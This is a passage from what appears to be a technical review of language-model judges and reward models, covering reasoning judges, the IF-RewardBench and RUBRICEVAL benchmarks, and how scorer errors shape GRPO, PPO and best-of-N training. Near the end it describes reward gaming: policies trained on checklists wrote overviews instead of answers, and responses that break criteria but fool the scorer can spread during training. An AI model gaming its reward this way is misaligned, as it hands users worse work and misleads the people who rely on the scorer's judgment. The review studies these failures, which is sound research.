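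With reasoning on, the 1.7B judge scored 60.1%, the same as the 4B judge without reasoning. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the smaller judge reached that score with about 30% less compute. But a model reads its prompt in parallel and writes its reasoning one token at a time, so a verdict with reasoning takes longer than these compute ratios suggest.

Jayarao and colleagues also tested resistance to padding by having another model make the wrong responses wordier. On Chat Hard pairs, the 4B judge kept its original verdict 59% of the time without reasoning and 72% with it. Reasoning did not help on Chat Hard when they instead added a sentence attributing one response to a well-known system or a human expert. Consistency in that test was slightly lower with reasoning (84%) than without it (86%).

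### Training a judge to reason

Qwen 3 learned to reason mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code. Several groups have trained models to reason specifically about which of two responses is better, usually with reinforcement learning.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes its reasoning, and rates each answer from 1 to 10. A formula then scores the output, giving 1 point for correct formatting. The judge earns 2 more points if its ratings put the answers in the same order as the label, and loses 1.5 if they don't. It can earn up to 1.2 further points for ratings close to the label's and for separating the two answers widely enough.

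The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several judgments of the same pair with one another. For a judgment with reward r, it computes the advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the judge produces eight well-formatted judgments of a pair, two of them correct, and none earns a bonus. The correct ones have a reward of 3 and the others −0.5, so μ is 0.375 and σ is about 1.52. The advantages are +1.73 for the two correct judgments and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. The judge moves towards whatever reasoning led to the correct verdicts, without anyone having written an example of good reasoning.

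Chen and colleagues compared the resulting judges with two baselines built on the same Qwen2.5 models, one only prompted and the other given ordinary fine-tuning on the same set of judgments. The main results are for two test sets other than Chat Hard and Precise IF. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the labels.

| Judge | PandaLM, 3B | PandaLM, 7B | JudgeLM, 3B | JudgeLM, 7B |
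|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 64.0 | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 70.6 | 73.6 | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| JudgeLRM | 77.7 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 83.7 |

On PandaLM, which has human labels, JudgeLRM beat the fine-tuned judges by 7 points at the smaller size and 5 at the larger. On JudgeLM, whose labels come from GPT-4 like those in the training data, the advantage was between 0 and 2 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped mainly when the test differed from the training data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training method changed too. The judges were also prompted to assess general qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail, so the gains are little evidence of how well they follow a particular criterion.

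*RM-R1* (2025) adds a stage before reinforcement learning in which the judge learns from reasoning written by stronger models, because smaller models trained with reinforcement learning alone often failed to find good rubrics. GRPO helps explain this failure. If all eight judgments in a group are wrong in the same way, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair. *RM-R1* also has the judge classify each request as a chat or reasoning task before handling it, and write its own rubric for chat tasks.

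The 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored 74.6% on Chat Hard, 9 points above Eurus-RM-7b, a classifier of the same size. The two also differ in starting model and training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Other scorers of similar size did better than RM-R1. The 8B classifiers ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward had already reached 76.8% and 87.3% in 2024, and Qwen 3 4B with reasoning on scored 78.8% without being trained as a judge. So on Chat Hard, at this size, a judge trained to reason had not beaten a classifier trained on well-chosen data.

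Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used reinforcement learning in *J1*. They turned requests with and without checkable answers into comparisons with a known winner, so that a program could check every verdict. Their judges beat OpenAI's o1-mini and, on some benchmarks, the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They found that the judges' written reasoning included listing evaluation criteria, writing a reference answer to compare the responses with, and rechecking whether a response was correct.

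### Where reasoning adds little

By 2026 there was better evidence about when reasoning is worth the extra tokens. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without explicit reasoning, on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The extra tokens helped most in maths and coding. Reasoning added little on safety and knowledge questions, and it sometimes lowered accuracy.

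Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when a judge had to verify something step by step, made no difference when the better response was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in considerations unrelated to the request. This suggests that reasoning should help with Precise IF, where a judge has to check a rule sentence by sentence. That is still a prediction, because the gains they single out are in maths and coding, not precise instructions.

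They also found that larger judges could gain less from always picking the better of the two modes, answering with or without reasoning. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right without reasoning, and reasoning corrects 12 of its errors but introduces 5 new ones, always reasoning gives 87 right, while choosing the right mode every time gives 92. A larger judge makes fewer errors without reasoning, so there are fewer for reasoning to correct.

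In the Chat Hard results from Jayarao and colleagues, the gain instead grew with size, but their largest judge had only 4 billion parameters and started from 60%, so it still had many errors to correct. The benefit may well rise with size at first, because a judge must be capable enough to use its reasoning, and then fall as verdicts without reasoning improve. Neither study tested a model large enough to show whether this holds for the strongest judges.

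On safety, written criteria helped more than reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge scored 84.2% on RewardBench's Safety section with a plain verdict, 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with a rubric. For the 1.7B judge, reasoning added nothing and the rubric added 13 points. Whether a model should refuse a request depends on a policy. The rubric stated the policy that the benchmark's builders had in mind, which a judge cannot work out by reasoning alone. However, the 0.6B judge did slightly worse with the rubric than without it, so a judge must also be able to apply the criteria it receives.

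Longer reasoning also doesn't always improve a judge's verdicts. When Chen and colleagues gave JudgeLRM a small bonus for reasoning chains of more than 120 tokens, its agreement with the PandaLM labels didn't change, but its F1 score, which balances different kinds of wrong verdicts, fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found something similar with a test that needs no labels. A judge compares six answers to the same question, two at a time and in both orders. The test counts how often swapping the order changes the preference, and how many verdicts would have to change to form a consistent ranking (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent). Across 13 models, these measures agreed closely with accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs (rank correlation of about 0.8).

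Deeper reasoning improved consistency only slightly. Order-related inconsistency fell by 16% when the judge wrote its own rubric before judging. Feng and colleagues think that judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs of answers, and that a rubric sets the standard in advance. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, in which one model had written all six answers. The answers being compared also come from a single model in Precise IF and in most training that relies on a judge.

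Since reasoning costs more and helps unevenly, Zhang and colleagues trained a router that decides for each pair whether the judge should reason. It maximises expected accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget. A router that learned on one mix of tasks can overspend or choose badly on another, so theirs also prepares for less favourable mixes. During training, the weight of each example is proportional to

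exp((r̄ − r) / τ),

where r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average, and τ sets how pessimistic the router is. With τ = 1, a pair with a wrong verdict counts e ≈ 2.7 times as much as one with a correct verdict. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy for the same cost than earlier routers when the mix of tasks changes.

### Why reasoning helps now when it hurt in 2023

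In 2023, GPT-4 scored about 4 points lower on LLMBar's adversarial pairs when it had to explain its evaluation before giving a verdict. The Qwen 3 results show the opposite effect, and position bias doesn't explain the difference. Jayarao and colleagues' accuracy and consistency figures imply the following percentages of Chat Hard pairs for the 4B judge.

| Mode | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Split |
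|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 46 | 26 | 27 |
| Reasoning on | 69 | 11 | 20 |

Reasoning more than halved the share of pairs for which the judge chose the wrong answer whichever answer came first. In 2023, written reasoning had slightly raised that share for GPT-4.

The best-supported explanation is that judges now write something more useful. The 2023 prompt asked for a brief explanation of the evaluation, which a judge can produce by listing the strengths of the response it already prefers. Judges that year did better when they solved the problem first. Reference answers also helped in Jayarao and colleagues' study, where an answer from a stronger model improved the 4B judge by 10 points without any reasoning, about half the gain from reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues' judges learned to write their own reference answers. However, nobody has shown that writing them causes the gains,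 because the evidence is only a description of what successful judges write.

Training is a second plausible explanation, though it is harder to test. Rewarding a model for correct final answers discourages reasoning that merely defends a first impression, because such reasoning often ends in the wrong verdict. GPT-4 had no comparable training in 2023. The training needn't involve judging, since Qwen 3 gained 19 points on Chat Hard with reasoning it had learned mostly from maths and code. A general habit of checking and revising may be enough.

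The comparison could also overstate the gain from reasoning, because a model trained to reason may be unusually weak when reasoning is turned off. A judge of the same size trained only to answer directly would be a fairer baseline.

If the second explanation is right, a reasoning judge is only as resistant to polish as its training labels. JudgeLRM learned from GPT-4's verdicts, so where GPT-4 rated a polished wrong answer higher, training rewarded reasoning that reached the same verdict. Program-checkable labels avoid this problem, but they exist only for criteria that a program can test.

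## 2025–2026: checking each constraint and ranking many answers

On LLMBar, RewardBench and Precise IF, a scorer usually passes an item by picking the one correct response. Training often depends on the other responses' scores too. GRPO, for example, compares each response's reward with its group's average. Real requests also tend to contain several requirements, and many answers meet only some of them. In 2026 several groups built benchmarks that test whether judges can check constraints one at a time or put partly correct answers in the right order.

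In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) also criticized earlier tests because most used single requests with constraints that a program can check, and many relied on scripts or language models for their labels without human verification. They released their own benchmark in March 2026 and presented it at the ACL conference in July.

### How IF-RewardBench defines a better answer

The benchmark has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of longer conversations, and 247 include a system prompt (standing orders from whoever set up the chatbot). The average instruction contains 5.4 constraints, which the builders wrote out as a checklist. For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote all eight responses, which keeps the writing quality similar, as in Precise IF.

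Two annotators independently decided whether each response met each constraint, and they agreed 92% of the time. An inspector rechecked every disagreement and about a third of the other cases. Checking programs from three older benchmarks supplied the first labels for the 218 instructions taken from those benchmarks. In a later round, annotators checked all the labels again.

To turn these labels into preferences, Wen and colleagues ranked one response above another only if the first was at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Suppose a user asks for advice on keeping basil fresh, in exactly five sentences, with an emoji at the end of each and no mention of fridges.

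- Response A meets all three constraints.
- Response B has five sentences and the emojis, but mentions fridges.
- Response C avoids fridges, but breaks the other two rules.
- Response D has five sentences, but breaks the other two rules.

A ranks above the other three. B ranks above D because it meets the emoji rule as well as the one constraint D meets. B and C are not ranked against each other, even though B meets more constraints, because C meets one that B breaks, and ranking them would require deciding which constraints matter more. Neither are C and D, so four of the six pairs count.

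Annotators then reviewed the pairs and kept 71.2%. They dropped pairs in which the losing response was better written, or in which both responses broke a constraint but the losing one broke it less badly. That left 9,145 pairs, about 11 per instruction. The better response is longer in 49% of these pairs, so favoring longer responses gives no advantage. A scorer that ignored the constraints should get about half the pairs right.

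### Kendall's rank correlation

Wen and colleagues score each ranking with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. If a judge puts R pairs in the right order and W in the wrong order, with no ties,

τ = (R − W) / (R + W).

A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.2 means 60% and a τ of 0.6 means 80%.

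Ties are common when a judge counts how many constraints each response meets, so the benchmark uses a variant called τ_b. If the judge ties T pairs that the labels rank, it becomes

τ_b = (R − W) / √((R + W)(R + W + T)).

In the basil example, suppose a judge assesses A, B and C correctly but credits D with meeting all three constraints. It ranks A above B and C, ties A with D, and wrongly ranks D above B. Then R = 2, W = 1 and T = 1, so τ_b = 1/√12 = 0.29. The simple conversion gives 64% of pairs in the right order, while counting the tie as half gives 62.5%. The percentages below use the simple conversion, so they may be slightly too high for judges that often give ties.

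### Rankings with and without a checklist

In the first of two tests, the judge marks each constraint on the checklist as met or not met, and a response's score is the share of constraints it meets. In the second, a general language model compares every pair of responses without the checklist, and Elo ratings, a system from chess, turn the results into a ranking. Only the second test works for reward models, which rank the responses by their own scores. The table gives τ_b averaged over the three types of instruction.

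| Scorer | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.000 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.133 |
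| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | – | 0.124 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | – | 0.081 |
| RRM-32B, trained to reason | – | 0.072 |
| RM-R1, 32B, trained to reason | – | 0.052 |

With the checklist, Gemini-3-Pro ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, GPT-5.1 76%, GLM-4.6 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 54%. New human annotators and inspectors, working together under the original labelling procedure, ordered about 88% correctly.

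All eight dedicated reward models averaged between 0.020 and 0.133, which means ordering 51% to 57% of pairs correctly. Two of them exceeded 0.2 on multi-turn conversations, at 0.205 and 0.208. The Skywork model had led the published results on Precise IF. Wen and colleagues also ran it on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where it matched DeepSeek-V3.2 at 88.1%, but DeepSeek scored more than twice as high as Skywork on their own benchmark. Training a judge to reason didn't help. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, scored 0.178 without a checklist, well ahead of RRM and RM-R1 at the same size.

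Without a checklist, however, two general models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B (0.048), scored lower than the best three reward models. Language may also affect the scores, because the benchmark mixes Chinese and English instructions and a reward model trained mostly on English preferences would be at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues did not report results for each language.

All nine general models run on both tests in the main results scored higher with the checklist, and weaker models tended to gain more. Gemini-3-Flash gained 0.06, GLM-4.6 0.15 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.18. As on Precise IF, spelling out the criteria seems to help. The comparison is imperfect because the judge is given one response at a time in the first test and two in the second.

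Most of the apparent extra difficulty of system prompts without a checklist comes from 50 of the 247 instructions that have them. In these 50, the system prompt and the user often contradict each other. In one, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. By convention, the labels give priority to the system prompt. On these items, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, which means it ranked about 22% of pairs correctly, and the Skywork model scored −0.489. Scores this far below zero indicate that both models distinguished between the responses but usually preferred those that followed the user's instructions.

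If each instruction counts equally, removing these 50 would raise GLM-4.6's system-prompt score from 0.189 to about 0.38, close to its 0.359 on single requests. The Skywork model's score would rise from 0.039 to about 0.17, but its overall average would still be below 0.2.

### Missed violations

Annotators marked 74.6% of the constraints as met, so a judge can look accurate by approving nearly everything. Wen and colleagues therefore report two F1 scores, one for met constraints and one for violations. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of met constraints that it recognises):

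F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A judge that always answered "met" would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1, so its F1 for met constraints would be 2 × 0.746 / 1.746 = 0.854. Its F1 for violations would be zero. The benchmark averages F1 over examples, which probably makes the true baseline slightly lower than 0.854.

Seven of the ten open models scored 0.854 or less on met constraints. The last two columns of the table are estimates, found by solving for the error rates that would produce both F1 scores if 74.6% of constraints were met. They are rough because the published scores are averages.

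| Judge | F1, met | F1, violated | Violations caught | Met constraints wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% | 5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 59% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 43% | 6% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 17% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 31% | 26% |
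| Always "met" | 0.854 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The F1 scores of Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen-2.5-72B differ by only 0.07 on met constraints but by 0.43 on violated ones. By these estimates, Qwen-2.5-72B misses about five in six violations. Llama-3.1-8B rejects more constraints, but it rejects met ones almost as often as violated ones, so its verdicts are of little use for telling the two apart.

This also explains the weak rankings. Two responses to the same instruction often differ in whether they meet one or two constraints, so a judge that misses the violation has no basis for ranking the better response higher.

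### Which constraints are hardest

Wen and colleagues compared types of constraint using the Matthews correlation between verdicts and labels, which gives no credit for always answering "met". Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, such as a limit of 1,000 words or output in JSON. They did worst on style and on what the benchmark calls situation, where the model must write from within a role or scenario, such as that of an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease. The gap between judges and people was also widest there.

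Judges also handled a list of simultaneous requirements better than a chain of steps with separate rules or a condition such as "if the painting contains an animal, answer in English; otherwise, in Chinese". With a condition, the judge must first work out which branch applies.

Rankings were generally less accurate when instructions had more constraints or when conversations ran to four or more turns. Very short instructions with a system prompt were an exception, because they include many of the conflicts described above. Accuracy also fell when stronger models had written the responses. Their answers break fewer constraints and are more alike, so the judge has fewer differences to rank them by. A judge that ranks a weak model's answers well may therefore do worse as that model improves.

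### Size, reasoning and repeated verdicts

Larger models ranked responses better within each family. The table gives τ_b and violation F1 with the checklist.

| Family | τ_b | F1, violated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B → 72B | 0.094 → 0.181 | 0.151 → 0.251 |
| Qwen 3, 8B → 32B | 0.230 → 0.285 | 0.282 → 0.336 |
| Llama, 8B (3.1) → 70B (3.3) | 0.089 → 0.238 | 0.297 → 0.335 |

The larger Llama model was also a newer version, so size alone may not explain its gain. A model's generation matters at least as much as its size, since Qwen-3-8B beat Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nine times larger. These are prompted judges, and the pattern matches Chat Hard, where size helped prompted judges more than it helped reward models.

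Reasoning explains only part of the newer generation's advantage. With reasoning turned off, Qwen-3-32B's score fell from 0.285 to 0.253, still well above Qwen-2.5-72B's. GLM-4.6 relied far more on reasoning, and its score fell from 0.422 to 0.284 without it. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's score to 0.484, but raised Qwen-3-32B's by only 0.01. GLM-4.6's errors therefore seem more random than Qwen-3-32B's.

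### One criterion at a time

A second benchmark from March 2026, *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues), uses yes-or-no judgments instead of ranking. Each of its 3,486 items has an instruction, a response and one criterion, and the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and on violated ones, so always answering "met" earns 50%.

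Language models also produced the labels. Four judges first assessed whole checklists, and the builders kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The same four judges then assessed each of these criteria separately. Cases on which they now agreed became the easy subset. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the rest, and the cases on which both agreed became the hard subset.

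GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, scored 84.4% on the easy subset and 55.97% on the hard one, not far above chance. On the hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini-3-Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score is biased downward because it was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the subset, and o3's is biased upward because it helped set the labels. In a sample of 160 items from the whole benchmark, the labels matched human judgments 85% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro may therefore be about as accurate as the labels allow.

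Checking criteria separately worked better than checking a whole list at once. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it checked criteria one at a time and 70.4% with the list, but it was also one of the four judges, and the selection process favoured its separate verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B, which took no part in the labelling, still scored 7.5 points higher with separate checks (77.4% against 69.9%). The drawback is that a response with ten criteria needs ten calls.

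Pan and colleagues also found that the choice of judge can change benchmark results considerably. One set of responses from Qwen2.5-7B scored 80% when GPT-4o checked whole lists without reasoning, and 55% when GPT-5.1 did the same. Checking each item separately, with reasoning, narrowed the range across three judges from 25 points to 12.

Judges struggled with roles and personas here too, but they also struggled with format, which was among the easier types in IF-RewardBench. The way the criteria were selected may explain the difference. The builders removed the criteria on which all four judges agreed, and judges usually agree on simple format rules.

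### Whether newer judges do better

The best models of 2026 judge clear, separate criteria almost as accurately as people do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,458 human-labelled checks on long research reports and on records of AI agents writing code, which average 49,000 tokens. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, against 94.5% for human annotators. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people 90.5%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% on the reports and 61.7% on the coding records. The checks exclude criteria that were subjective or combined several conditions, so these results don't cover the types that are hardest for AI judges.

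Even accurate checks can produce a mediocre ranking. Suppose two responses differ on one of five constraints, and a judge gets each verdict right 90% of the time, independently. The judge will rank the pair correctly 66% of the time, tie it 26% of the time and reverse it 8% of the time, for a τ_b of about 0.67.

When violations are rare, strong judges can be less accurate than one that approves everything. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 555 of 653 constraints (85.0%) as met and the rest as partly met or violated, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge at 85.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 (82.8%) and GPT-5.2 (80.9%), both with reasoning, scored below that baseline.

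However, accuracy understates how well these two judges perform. F1 averaged over the three labels is 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.62 for GPT-5.2, but only 0.31 for the judge that always answers "yes". The two models find violations, but they also reject some constraints that people accepted. All the judges that Lee and colleagues examined label by label were weakest on partly met constraints, which they tended to mark as fully met.

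Progress is less clear when the judge has no checklist. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models on 202 pairs from IF-RewardBench in September. Kimi-K3 got 73.8% right, Gemma-4-31B 69.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 53.0%, with margins of error of 6 or 7 points. By the simple conversion, Gemini-3-Flash had earlier ordered about 76% of pairs correctly and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 64%. The newer open models had therefore roughly caught up with the smaller commercial models of late 2025, but not clearly passed them. DeepSeek's apparent decline may come from the prompt, because Cao and colleagues asked which response was better overall, whereas Wen and colleagues told judges to put instruction-following first.

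The gain is clearer on Precise IF. Wen and colleagues had judges compare two responses at a time, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 79.4% and GPT-5-mini 71.3%, both above the best results of mid-2025. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published IF-RewardBench rankings for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

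## What the scores imply for training on stated criteria

When a scorer gives a higher score to a response that breaks the criterion than to one that meets it, training pushes the policy towards breaking the criterion. The damage depends on how often this happens and on whether the errors are random or all favour the same kind of response.

### From error rate to training signal

Take only the pairs in which one response meets the criterion and the other doesn't. Suppose the scorer gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. A correct ranking pushes the policy one step towards the criterion and a wrong ranking pushes it one step away, so the average push is

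(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

A scorer with 90% accuracy pushes the policy toward following the criterion 80% as strongly as a perfect scorer would. The push falls to 40% at 70% accuracy, 20% at 60%, and zero at 50%. Below 50% it is negative, so training makes the policy worse at following the criterion.

If the scorer can also give ties, the push is the share of pairs it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. Kendall's τ measures nearly the same thing, so the IF-RewardBench results can be read as shares of a perfect push. Gemini-3-Pro with a checklist scored 0.609, or about 61% of a perfect push, and the best dedicated reward model scored 0.133, or about 13%.

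*Checking the Checkers*, a review of errors in automatic checkers, gives the equivalent formula for yes-or-no rewards. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of bad responses and rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) puts the factor at

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which is 1 − 2e when both rates equal e. A judge that rarely notices violations therefore gives little signal, however seldom it rejects a good response. The error rates estimated in the previous section give a J of about 0.10 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.54 for Gemini-3-Pro.

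GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so random errors weaken the push more on criteria that the policy rarely meets. If half the responses meet the criterion and e is 0.2, the push shrinks to 60%, as the formula gives. If only 10% meet it, the same error rate shrinks the push to about 41%, because false acceptances raise the standard deviation.

### When the push reverses

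Errors on LLMBar were not random, since most reward models and weaker judges of 2023 leaned towards the attractive wrong answer. The AlpacaFarm reward model with human labels, which Zeng and colleagues tested, got 70% of the natural pairs right and 38% of the adversarial ones. Its push is therefore +0.40 on natural pairs and −0.24 on adversarial pairs. If a share s of the pairs in training resemble the adversarial kind, the average push is

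0.40(1 − s) − 0.24s = 0.40 − 0.64s.

The push toward following instructions is 0.40 with no adversarial pairs, 0.24 when a quarter of the pairs are adversarial, and 0.08 when half are. It reaches zero at s = 0.625, so this reward model would make the policy follow instructions less well only if more than 62.5% of the pairs resembled LLMBar's hardest ones.

Judges probably err less often on ordinary training samples than on LLMBar's adversarial examples. In LLMBar's Neighbor subset, the wrong answer usually came from a stronger model than the correct one, whereas both responses in a training comparison usually come from the same policy. LLMBar also used ChatGPT as a judge to filter for difficult examples, and training samples aren't filtered this way.

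But training changes the mix of responses. Suppose half of a policy's responses meet the criterion, 45% plainly break it, and 5% break it but look better than a correct answer. The scorer ranks a correct response above a plain violation 70% of the time and above an attractive violation 38% of the time. Assume it also ranks attractive violations above plain ones 70% of the time. Only a tenth of the violations are attractive at the start, so the policy meets the criterion more often at first. But the scorer ranks attractive violations above each of the other two kinds of response more often than not, so their share keeps growing.

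If each kind of response spreads in proportion to its average margin over the others, compliance rises from 50% to about 72%. By then 62.5% of the remaining violations are attractive, and compliance starts to fall. It returns to 50% after a little over twice the training time it took to peak. An early rise in compliance therefore doesn't guarantee a good final result. Developers limit the drift by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point and by stopping training early. The problem also arises only if the policy sometimes produces attractive violations to begin with.

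There is some evidence of such drift. The responses that AlpacaFarm's reward model selected grew longer as it chose from more samples. Policies can also game a reward built from explicit criteria. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), policies trained to satisfy checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers dealt with this by adding a requirement to every checklist for a direct, on-topic answer in a fitting tone. None of these observations measures the share of adversarial pairs during training, so nobody knows how close real runs come to 62.5%.

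### Selecting the best of several responses

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a scorer, because the policy doesn't change. The scorer still has to pick the best of N responses, and a larger N makes it more likely that one of them breaks the criteria but scores well. If 5% of responses break the criteria and the scorer rates them above all the others, the chance of selecting one is 19% with 4 samples, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64.

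Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on prompts from seven standard tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average results on the tasks. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, the task closest to following a stated criterion, which uses instructions with constraints that a program can check. Malik and colleagues point out that IFEval results also correlate less with the other tasks, so IFEval may simply measure a separate skill.

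The 0.87 correlation also depends on the setup. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger models got so many of their 16 attempts right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The 113 reward models also vary widely in quality, so part of the correlation comes from telling bad reward models from decent ones, which is easier than ranking the good ones.

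Wen and colleagues ran a best-of-8 test that measures instruction following directly. A single language model wrote eight responses to each of 300 fresh instructions from a chat platform. Annotators marked which constraints each response met, and 15 scorers picked the best response.

Wen and colleagues report that IF-RewardBench predicts these results much better than older benchmarks do. For judging without a checklist, a rough check using their published scores gives a Kendall's τ between benchmark score and selection quality of about 0.83 for IF-RewardBench, 0.63 for LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.61 for Precise IF. The gap is uncertain because there are only 15 scorers. IF-RewardBench also has an advantage because the same annotation procedure produced both its labels and those in the selection test.

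The selected responses differ little in how many constraints they meet. Without a checklist, GPT-5-mini, the best judge, picked responses that met 85.7% of their constraints on average. The figure was 81.7% for the Skywork V2 reward model and 79.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose ranking score on IF-RewardBench was zero. Random picks would probably score close to Llama's 79.6%. If so, Skywork V2 improved on random picks by about a third as much as GPT-5-mini did.

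Checklists affected which responses the models picked less than they affected the rankings. Of the 12 general models, 8 picked better responses without a checklist, although their rankings on IF-RewardBench were more accurate with one. Ties may be the reason, because a judge that misses violations gives several responses a perfect score, and the test then averages over all of them.

Ties also spoiled selection in Landesberg's study of GPT-5 as a judge of general quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the judge rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg then measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieved:

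recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick).

Recovery was only 21%. Much of the 0.47 correlation came from prompts whose four responses were all good or all bad, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two-thirds of comparisons were ties because the judge used only about 20 different ratings. In a separate test with two responses at a time, asking the judge to compare them directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%.

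Landesberg didn't measure training, but GRPO has the same weakness, because it too depends on differences between responses to the same prompt.

### Reinforcement learning with better and worse reward models

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm related to GRPO. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on nine tasks and 60.3 after training with DPO instead. The table groups the reward models by how they were built.

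| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 8B, with training prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.5 | 76.2–85.9 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu 8B, trained on reversed labels | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 67.9, 54.2, 21.9 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two built on Tulu 8B, trained only on Skywork data | 66.7, 65.6 | 88.3, 87.1 | 57.0, 58.5 |
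| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9, 71.9, 69.4 | 88.9, 88.6, 89.3 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |

The second row fits the error-rate argument well. Guessing scores 50% on the original RewardBench. The reward model that scored 54.2% was barely better than chance, and the policy trained with it ended with the same score it started with. The reward model that scored 21.9% was well below chance, and its policy's score fell by 16 points.

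Among the nine reward models in the first row, accuracy made no visible difference to the policy's score. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, while the least accurate of the nine produced a policy that scored 60.2. This suggests that above some moderate level of accuracy, something else limits the policy, perhaps the training prompts, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, or what an 8B model can learn.

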